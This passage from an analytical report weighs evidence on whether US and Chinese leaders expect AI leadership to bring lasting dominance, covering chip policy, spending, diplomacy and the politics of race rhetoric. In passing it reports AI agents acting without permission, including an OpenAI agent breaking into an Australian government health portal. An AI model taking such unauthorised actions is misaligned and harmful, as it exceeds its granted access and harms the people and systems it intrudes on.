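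Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October. Some of the chips may have come through other sellers, Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sales, or the sources may have been wrong. Even a much smaller stockpile would mean that Beijing was refusing chips that its companies badly wanted. The asking price in mainland China for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October.

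Chinese officials say they are holding back because they fear that a flood of American processors would hurt China's own chip industry and that the chips could be a cybersecurity risk. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need sales to fund their next generation of chips, and their customers would mostly prefer Nvidia. Washington had also shown that it could cut off the supply suddenly when it stopped H20 sales for a few months in 2025, and Lutnick's remark about addiction had made the danger of dependence plain.

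A leader who expected someone to win the race by 2028 should have set these worries aside, because the H200 is better than anything Chinese companies make, and a strong chip industry in 2035 would not help a country that had lost its independence in 2028. But a leader who expected the contest to last for decades could accept a slower start in return for chips that no foreign government can withhold. That leader might hold the middle claim, or might hold the strong claim but think the decisive moment is far off.

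A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a leader holds the strong claim and expects the decisive moment within five years, a 15% chance that the leader holds it but expects the moment later, a 50% chance that the leader holds the middle claim, and a 20% chance that the leader holds the weak claim. A leader who expects the moment within five years has a 5% chance of turning away chips like these, and any other leader has a 50% chance. If the leader turns them away, the probability of the strong claim with a short timetable falls from 15% to under 2%, while the probability of the strong claim with a long timetable rises slightly, to 17%. In this example, the refusal is good evidence that the leader does not expect a decisive moment within five years, but it is no evidence against a belief in eventual dominance.

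Beijing's exceptions also suggest that officials want Chinese models to stay near the frontier, though they weigh that against self-sufficiency. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, officials were willing to let companies use some H200s to train models, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running models after training. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its aim. A government that cared only about using AI in hospitals and factories would have had less reason to make an exception for training.

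Beijing's refusal may also have set China back less than it seemed to, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The American rule of 16 November was meant to stop this. If Beijing keeps blocking H200s after its companies lose their overseas compute, that will be much stronger evidence that it is not in a hurry. Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments, and Kress, now its interim head, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But the chips already in Hong Kong need only Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

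### Shortage or disbelief

Low Chinese spending may not reflect Chinese leaders' beliefs, because companies that cannot get chips have nothing to put in a data centre. China could be spending a fifth as much as the United States even if Xi were desperate to win the AI race.

There is good evidence that chip shortages have held Chinese companies back. Rhodium reports that Tencent's capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. It contrasts Tencent with Alibaba, which can produce its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad. Spending across the industry then rose sharply in 2026 as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC supplied more chips and access to H200s seemed to improve, which is what we would expect if chip supply had been limiting spending.

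Chip orders show the same unmet demand. American rules allow China to buy the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card. In September, China's industry ministry asked companies how many they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). A few weeks later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million. Nvidia may be able to supply only 5% to 10% of that, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

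Chinese AI companies are limited by financing as well as chips. Rhodium found that the revenue of China's AI laboratories covers less than 8% of the industry's spending in 2026. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (money left after running costs and investment) was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's analysis, said that financing would "be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company can't afford to train the largest models.

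China's government can do more about a shortage of money than about a shortage of chips. The big American companies also ran short of cash in 2026 and borrowed $163 billion in six months, mostly by selling bonds. Chinese AI firms depend more on selling shares and on bank loans, and the state owns China's largest banks. If Xi thought that China's future might depend on DeepSeek, he could tell those banks to lend to it.

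So the shortage explains a good deal about Chinese companies but less about Chinese leaders, who have not done all they could to relieve it. They have held back chips that were already in Hong Kong, and they have not publicly offered to pay for the largest training runs. *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that an official Communist Party publication warned in November 2026 against building data centres without enough demand. The warning was sensible, since much of China's data-centre space is empty, but a government racing to lead in AI would probably worry more about building too little.

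The objection is harder to answer for the chip funds. A leader who held the strong claim and thought chips were the main obstacle would put money into chipmakers before laboratories, as Beijing has done. Giving DeepSeek another 100 billion yuan would achieve little if there were no chips for it to buy. The better test will come when Chinese factories can make enough good chips, because a shortage could then no longer explain a decision to leave the laboratories to find their own money.

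### Keeping people and companies at home

Some recent measures suggest that Beijing thinks the stakes are rising. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, though they had not formally banned such trips. Officials worried that travellers might give away secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in 2018. The fear of arrest has nothing to do with how powerful AI will become, but the fear of leaks suggests that officials think Chinese companies have knowledge worth protecting.

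Beijing has also acted to keep a foreign company from owning Manus, a promising start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks for users. Its founders are Chinese, but it had moved to Singapore before the American company Meta agreed to buy it at the end of 2025. Chinese regulators demanded that the companies undo the deal, and by August 2026 Manus was preparing to operate independently again, as ChinaTechNews reported.

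This decision makes founders and investors worry that Beijing will stop them from selling to the highest bidder, which makes it harder for Chinese AI companies to raise money abroad when they need it. Beijing must think the industry is valuable if it was willing to accept that harm. But Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it would be a strange place to start for a government mainly concerned about superintelligence.

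China protects other industries in similar ways, such as by restricting exports of technology for processing rare earths and making battery materials. The battery restrictions are not usually taken as evidence that Xi expects batteries to bring permanent dominance. The measures on travel and takeovers are therefore consistent with all three claims. They are mainly evidence against the idea that China's leaders regard AI as an ordinary consumer business.

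### Giving models away

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, including Kimi K3, so even the American armed forces can run these "open-weight" models. A government that thought a small lead could turn into lasting dominance should be very reluctant to allow this.

In 2026 the press reported that Beijing might limit foreign access to such models. In DigiChina's forum on the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai, Rebecca Arcesati said it was unclear whether officials were worried about unsafe AI or about losing know-how. Kendra Schaefer gave two further reasons to expect less openness: training is becoming so expensive that companies may need to charge for their models, and more powerful models are more dangerous to release.

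For now, the Chinese government continues to support open-source AI. Schaefer noted that Xi had repeated China's commitment to it in Shanghai, though she expected stricter testing before models are released. In her view, free Chinese models offer a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, especially while there are few cheap, open American alternatives. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets Chinese officials, made this argument more bluntly in *Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted China to win over other countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality, at a loss if necessary, and thought open models were frustrating American companies' hopes of a monopoly.

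Di is a scholar and does not speak for Xi, but his reasoning shows why open release is ambiguous evidence. A country that is behind gives away less by publishing its models, because the leader already has better ones, and free models reduce the leader's profits. Someone who believes the strong claim might therefore favour openness while China trails, to slow the Americans down. Continued openness will become better evidence against the strong claim as Chinese models get closer to the lead.

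The World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding Xi celebrated in Shanghai, is part of the same effort to find users abroad. Schaefer thought it might appeal to developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules others have written. China's earlier attempts to set up such organisations have had little success, and she wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she would believe in this one.

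China gives up very little by founding an international body, so this is weaker evidence than its chip policy. But the aim resembles David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan's definition of winning as market share. Officials who pursue market share expect foreign customers to keep having a choice between American and Chinese AI. If Beijing restricted its open models by delaying them for safety tests or charging foreign users a fee, that would still be consistent with competing for customers. But if it kept the most capable models secret even from Chinese companies, and gave up the foreign users it has worked to attract, that would be much harder to explain without the strong claim.

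## Private accounts and talks between the two governments

Officials have less reason to exaggerate in private than in a speech. A cabinet secretary who tells colleagues that China must not get ahead in AI isn't reassuring voters or warning Beijing, and colleagues who read the same intelligence can object if the claim is inflated. The tape of Kennedy's meeting with Webb is valuable for this reason. It also records a long stretch of conversation, so historians can check Kennedy's remark that he wasn't that interested in space against the rest of what was said.

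Most private remarks instead reach the public because somebody remembers a striking comment and repeats it to a journalist, who prints it if it is striking enough. To illustrate how much this selection matters with invented numbers, suppose that officials who hold the strong claim sound alarmed about China in half of their private remarks on AI, and that other officials sound alarmed in a tenth of theirs. If we overheard one of an official's remarks at random and it was alarmed, a 30% estimate that the official held the strong claim would rise to about 68%. But if a journalist heard 40 of the official's remarks and printed the most alarming, the estimate should stay close to 30%, because almost any official would have made at least one alarmed remark.

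### Biden's officials in private

Axios reported that Biden's top officials were far blunter about beating China in private than in public. They had a reason to be milder in public, since Biden was trying to keep competition with Beijing under control, and his 2024 memorandum on AI discussed global norms as well as the American lead. Axios's account therefore makes it less likely that they saw AI as just one priority among several.

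Bluntness is much less useful for separating the middle claim from the strong one, because it shows how much officials care about the result but not what they think the winner gets. An official could be desperate to beat China because AI might give the Chinese navy a large advantage for ten years. If the officials were talking to journalists, they may also have wanted to sound tough, because Biden's critics often called him soft on China.

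Sullivan said some of this publicly in January 2025, when he had only days left as national security adviser. He called Axios to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. But a departing official risks little by issuing such a warning, and will look wise if it comes true. In later interviews he was more careful, treating the claim that AI leadership is decisive as one possibility among several.

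Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years. He thought it would have profound economic, military and intelligence consequences, so he considered continued American leadership fundamental to national security. To explain why, he quoted Kennedy's September 1962 speech at Rice University, in which Kennedy said that America could help decide whether space became a sea of peace or a theatre of war only if it was pre-eminent.

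Ten weeks after giving the Rice speech that Buchanan quotes, Kennedy told Webb in private that nobody believed the government's talk of pre-eminence. Buchanan may well have been more sincere about AI than Kennedy was about space. But he was describing a lead that lets a country influence how others use a technology, which is less than permanent control over them. He was also an adviser, so his views are only indirect evidence of what Biden or Sullivan believed.

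### Intelligence on China and the silence of the Politburo

American intelligence agencies could in principle know what Xi says about AI in private. In its March 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China's State Council had announced roughly the same goal, with the same date, in its 2017 plan. The agencies may have had secret sources that confirmed it, but the public assessment adds little to the plan.

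The assessment is also about what China wants to achieve, and knowing that does not show how much Xi thinks depends on achieving it. A government can want to be the most influential AI power for the same reasons it wants to lead in shipbuilding or electric cars.

American intelligence agencies have been more specific about Taiwan. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. American officials do not appear to have disclosed anything similar about Xi and AI. They may have nothing to disclose, or they may be protecting a source.

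There is almost no comparable private evidence about the Politburo. No recording, memoir or leaked transcript of its members discussing AI among themselves appears to be public. Such material occasionally gets out of China. Zhao Ziyang, who lost his post as party leader in 1989, secretly recorded memoirs that were published in 2009, after his death. In 2019 the *New York Times* obtained internal speeches that Xi had given about Xinjiang five years earlier. If similar material about AI gets out, outsiders may learn in the 2030s or 2040s what Xi was telling his colleagues in 2026.

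Until then, comparing the two governments' private remarks would be misleading. American officials talk to reporters, leave office every few years and give long interviews afterwards, so their most dramatic comments tend to become public. If a Politburo member had told Xi last year that China would lose its independence unless it built superintelligence first, we would probably not know. The lack of reported remarks like this is therefore very weak evidence about what the Politburo believes.

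### The meetings in Beijing and Washington

Diplomacy also provides evidence of what leaders believe, because both governments have to decide what to raise with each other and what to give up. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

The Beijing meeting produced more on trade, including a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, than on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings. Some discussion of AI had probably begun before September, since Xi spoke in Washington of continuing it.

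The main preparation for Washington took place in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks. Their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

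Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had made one of the boldest statements by any American leader, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. In June he had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth (2026) in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Taken literally, the September remark is the strong claim, because many other things would still matter if America could make up the loss in ten years.

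However, Bessent was about to negotiate with China, and a negotiator gains by seeming to care a great deal about something the other side wants concessions on. He then spent the autumn working on tariffs, farm exports and investment, which would be pointless if he thought the AI race might soon make them irrelevant. He could answer that America was going to win and that somebody had to handle trade in the meantime. His remark is still better evidence than Burgum's line about an arms race, because Bessent also acted on his concern when his department later helped write the chip restrictions of November 2026.

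Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's readout, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and together prevent its misuse. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that their armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

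The two governments left the details of the channel open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

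Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

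### One dialogue with two names

A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced the new talks as the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Someone who read only this document might conclude that by September 2026 the leaders of both countries expected AI far beyond human ability and had started negotiating about it.

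The Chinese version makes this much less plausible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and State Council texts, which match almost word for word. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. But the State Council wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI", and it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

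Trump had proposed the new name for all AI because he disliked the old one, so his use of it is not evidence that he expects superintelligence. It is not evidence of Xi's views either. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's announcement did not use it, and Xi still said "artificial intelligence" in the Chinese government's account of their next meeting.

Chinese media do use the Chinese term for "super intelligence" when they report what Americans say. *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report on Bessent's plans for the Shenzhen meeting from 凤凰网, the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, put the term in quotation marks. Someone searching Chinese news for the term in late 2026 would find many more uses than a year before, and could easily mistake Trump's choice of vocabulary for a change in Chinese thinking.

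On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Officials who plan to discuss tests before release presumably think some models could be dangerous, but this doesn't imply that they think any model will let one country dominate the other.

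### Guardrails and human control in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after the new American chip rule. Later accounts agree on the tone of the meeting but differ on what the leaders settled about AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least some minimal guardrails. They had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved when armed forces use AI to make decisions. He called this very important and said competition over AI would not affect it.

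China's account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism.

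Only the American side has publicly described an agreement on military AI. The Americans may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as an agreement about weapons. Or Xi may have agreed to something specific that his government preferred not to publish, since a promise about military AI could restrict the Chinese armed forces.

Bessent also describes the agreement in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the second version would allow a drone to choose a target without a person, provided that a person had ordered the operation.

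Neither version would require the United States to give up much. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required weapons to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are also hard to check, because a drone that can pick its own targets may look the same as one that waits for permission. A leader who privately expected AI to win the next war could make such a promise as easily as one who did not.

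It is also unclear whether the two governments held a session of the dialogue in November. The White House had said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council had said it would be in November. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders did talk about AI there. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session, and neither government appears to have announced one by 5 December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

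### What willingness to talk shows

A leader may talk to a rival about AI even while believing that the race is important. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, because both had just seen how much they could lose, and both kept building missiles afterward. If Trump and Xi each thought that AI could decide which of their countries dominated the other, they would have an especially strong reason to want a way to prevent misunderstandings.

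Fear of dangerous AI is one plausible motive. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* links the September agreement to several weeks of public alarm after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and reports emerged of AI agents acting without permission. Xi has also warned other audiences about losing control of AI, including in his July speech in Shanghai, so he did not invent the concern for Trump.

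Trade is the other obvious motive. Bessent and He, who led the September discussion of AI, are their countries' chief trade negotiators. The AI agreements were packaged with a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Leaders who hold a summit every couple of months also need something to announce, and a dialogue is easy to agree to because it sets no limits on chips, models or spending and either side can let it lapse.

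Trade was probably not the only motive, because they raised AI at each of their autumn meetings when they could have picked an easier subject. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was relatively straightforward to advance compared with AI and export controls. A leader could have either motive and believe any of the three claims about how decisive AI leadership is.

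Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen show that he was willing to give up little. On the day he spoke of guardrails, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned of harm to innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. Trump did accept that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, which is more than he had conceded in September, when he dismissed calls for a slowdown.

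Trump's rejection of global AI rules, like his opposition to domestic ones, is weak evidence that he thinks the race is decisive. He has long distrusted global bodies, so he would probably reject global rules even if he had no view about who would win.

Xi's support for common rules is just as ambiguous. Restrictions on the most advanced models would mostly affect American companies, because they have the most advanced models. Xi could therefore support such rules because he fears losing control of AI, or because he is desperate to win the race and wants to gain time.

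Each government has also suspected that calls to slow AI development help its rival. In September, after Amodei called for slower development, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering that would help the United States. Both reactions imply that whoever slows down will lose something. This is some evidence that neither government sees AI as just another technology, although each reaction was also a convenient way to dismiss a critic. The reactions don't show whether either leader thinks the loss would be permanent.

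Using the incident channel would be better evidence of leaders' beliefs than agreeing to create it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital network, a US official who reported it to Beijing would be admitting that an American company had lost control of its system, and might have to explain how the agent got in. A government that promptly sent such warnings, even when they embarrassed its leading companies or revealed what their models could do, would be giving up some secrecy and perhaps some of its lead to avoid a crisis. If it kept quiet until the other government found out, the channel would be no better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than a speech about human control.

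## The argument that the race is mostly an American story

Neither government has acted much as if it expects the first country with AGI to dominate the others permanently. One explanation is that the race between them is largely imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues this in the book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one.

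He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China's leaders have not adopted AGI as their goal. He says the story of a race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from the West, above all from people connected with the United States, and that many of these people gain investment, looser rules or influence by telling it. He concludes that the only real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

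Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the strong claim plausible and accepts that AI may at some point let whoever is ahead turn that lead into a lasting global advantage. But he calls it a fiction that the American and Chinese governments are already competing for that advantage. He could therefore be right about today's leaders even if superintelligence turns out to be decisive.

### Does a race need two runners?

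The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German atomic bomb. The scientists who started it feared that Germany had mounted a comparable effort, but Allied investigators discovered in late 1944 that it never had. So even if China is not trying to reach AGI first, American leaders may sincerely believe that they are in a race.

Countries can also compete hard while pursuing different goals. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that who is ahead may depend on how one defines the competition, and that Americans tend to define it as a race to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls this focus an obsession. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

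The United States and China can threaten each other's interests even if they have different aims for AI. If Chinese companies give away good models, American laboratories earn less money to spend on pursuing AGI. An American AGI would worry the Chinese armed forces whether or not Xi had ever wanted one. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the idea that the race will have a permanent winner but accepts that the competition with China is real.

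Ó hÉigeartaigh also expects some people to push their country to win the race to AGI, and others to dismiss AGI as a fantasy but want to stay ahead in AI as an important but ordinary technology. Both groups would support some of the same policies, which is one reason it is so hard to infer from a policy which group is in charge.

That mixture is a fair description of Washington. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who defined winning as market share, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States, which has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that a race to AGI is under way, though they accept that some people believe it has started. If they are right, perhaps no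 government is racing to AGI, not even the American one.

### What silence in Beijing is worth

Ó hÉigeartaigh cites the Chinese leadership's publications and spending as evidence that it has not made AGI its goal. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke point out that there is no sign of major state investment in a Manhattan-style project. When Chinese laboratories began to match Western models in 2024, the government responded by promoting AI adoption more strongly.

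Transformer adds that the AI Plus policy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. But the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. These sources are not fully independent, because the Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others.

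The article also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. This comparison is better evidence about Chinese investors than about Xi.

Specialists disagree about how to read the official texts, and a secretive government could leave its real aim out of them. China's leaders have hidden their aims before. Mao Zedong's public dismissal of the atomic bomb was a very poor guide to his beliefs. He told an American journalist in 1946 that the bomb was a "paper tiger", but in January 1955 he and his colleagues secretly decided to build one, and China tested it in October 1964.

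An AGI programme would be harder to hide than Mao's nuclear programme was. Mao's government could build the plants in remote areas and staff them with people it already controlled. An AGI programme using today's methods would need hundreds of thousands of chips from a few suppliers, and engineers who now work for private companies with foreign customers. A government running such a programme would have little reason to leave American chips waiting in Hong Kong.

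China's conduct is therefore much stronger evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument than its silence is. But it mainly supports his claims about what Beijing is doing now, and Chinese leaders could still privately believe that AI will bring dominance decades from now.

### Where the story comes from

According to Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of the race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of its best-known versions is American. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought the survival of the free world was at stake in the race to AGI.

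It is hard to find a Chinese military or academic author who claims that leading in AI would let one country dominate for good. Some Chinese military writers have predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human commanders to follow, but that is a forecast about how armies will fight, not about lasting dominance.

This contrast may exaggerate the difference between the two countries. American officials and executives explain their views in essays, podcasts and hearings. A Chinese strategist who thought AGI would be decisive might say so in an internal report that outsiders would never see. Foreign readers also depend on what translators choose to translate. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report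 that talk of superintelligence was beginning in China.

Americans did not invent the whole story either. Nick Bostrom was working in Oxford when he wrote about decisive strategic advantage, and American alarm about Chinese AI grew after the State Council published its 2017 plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote that talk of a race reflected real shifts in strategy, citing China's ambitious goals for global leadership as an example. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later statement that the race began as a fiction is hard to reconcile with this, unless the fiction is only the part about lasting dominance. On that reading, China said it wanted to lead, and people in the United States added that the leader would dominate for good.

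The American government has also helped spread the story. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that state actors and policy pundits largely drive talk of an AI cold war, because they see AI as central to national security and ideological competition.

Repetition can make officials seem surer than they were. Axios reported that Biden's officials talked bluntly about China in private and "basically said" that nothing else mattered. Amadori and colleagues attribute the whole passage to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, so their readers would think he had personally said that nothing else mattered. The words were the journalists' own loose paraphrase of several unnamed people.

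### Who gains from it

Companies have been warning Washington about Chinese AI for almost a decade, usually while asking the government for something. The examples in this table come from Transformer.

| Who | Year | The warning | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
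| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | 2018 | America would fall behind Chinese competitors | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | A Californian bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests of powerful models |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement | 2025 | America had to win an "AI War" | Support for his five-point plan |
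| OpenAI, in its submission to the AI Action Plan | 2025 | Authoritarian Chinese AI might prevail | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and invoked it in every policy proposal, which suggests that the company probably had other reasons for making those proposals. Altman's warning in 2017 is more damaging because he made a factual claim to people who could check it, and one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

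Agencies and politicians also gain. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In between, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and warned about China's progress. Palantir and Scale AI also lobbied for a bigger budget while selling to the Pentagon, and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022.

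In Congress, politicians who disagree about regulation can agree on winning the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America has to beat China in the race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying that she wants to win against China. It also quotes Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America must lead the world in AI and warned that AI needed safeguards. Biden had five days left in office and little to gain by saying this, so at least some of the politicians who talk about an AI race seem to mean it.

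Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lovely, in his criticism of the USCC, are right that these interests are a reason to check what companies say about China. But an interest doesn't show that someone is insincere. Heart surgeons earn money when they tell patients to have operations, and they usually believe the operations are needed. People who think AI will decide the future are also more likely than others to start AI companies, so the belief may come before the interest.

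American companies also have commercial interests on both sides of the debate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations. The company wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which would sell more chips without such controls, calls them misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's alarm because of its commercial interest would have to discount Nvidia's reassurance for the same reason.

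Some of the story's promoters had no products to sell. Transformer traces part of the Biden administration's thinking to researchers at RAND and CSET, both of which received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. (The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.) The researchers' ideas included the strong claim and the expectation that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly. They may have wanted influence, but a desire for profit doesn't explain their worry about AGI well.

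Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. A critic can see the fund as his motive for writing the essay, but someone who expected AGI soon would also want to invest in these companies. The fund is little help in judging whether he believes the strong claim, because chipmakers can prosper without any country dominating the others.

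Wang also doesn't fit the view that the story is only salesmanship. In 2025, the year of his advertisement, he wrote a paper with Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials who fear falling behind might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. This warning would not have helped Scale AI sell anything, and it suggests that Wang took the danger of a race seriously even as he called on America to win it.

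Companies tend to combine two separate claims: that the first country with AGI would dominate, and that China is racing to get there first. A company could sincerely believe the first claim and exaggerate the second, because fear of China moves officials to act. Samm Sacks of the research organisation New America told Transformer that it is "an open secret in DC" that if you attach the word China to anything, "you can get it done".

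Even if companies were cynical about the AI race, the officials who listened to them might have been sincere. A president who first heard of the race from an investor who stood to profit from it can still come to believe in it completely. The interests of the people who promote the idea are therefore much better evidence of how it spread than of what American leaders now think.

### What surveys have measured

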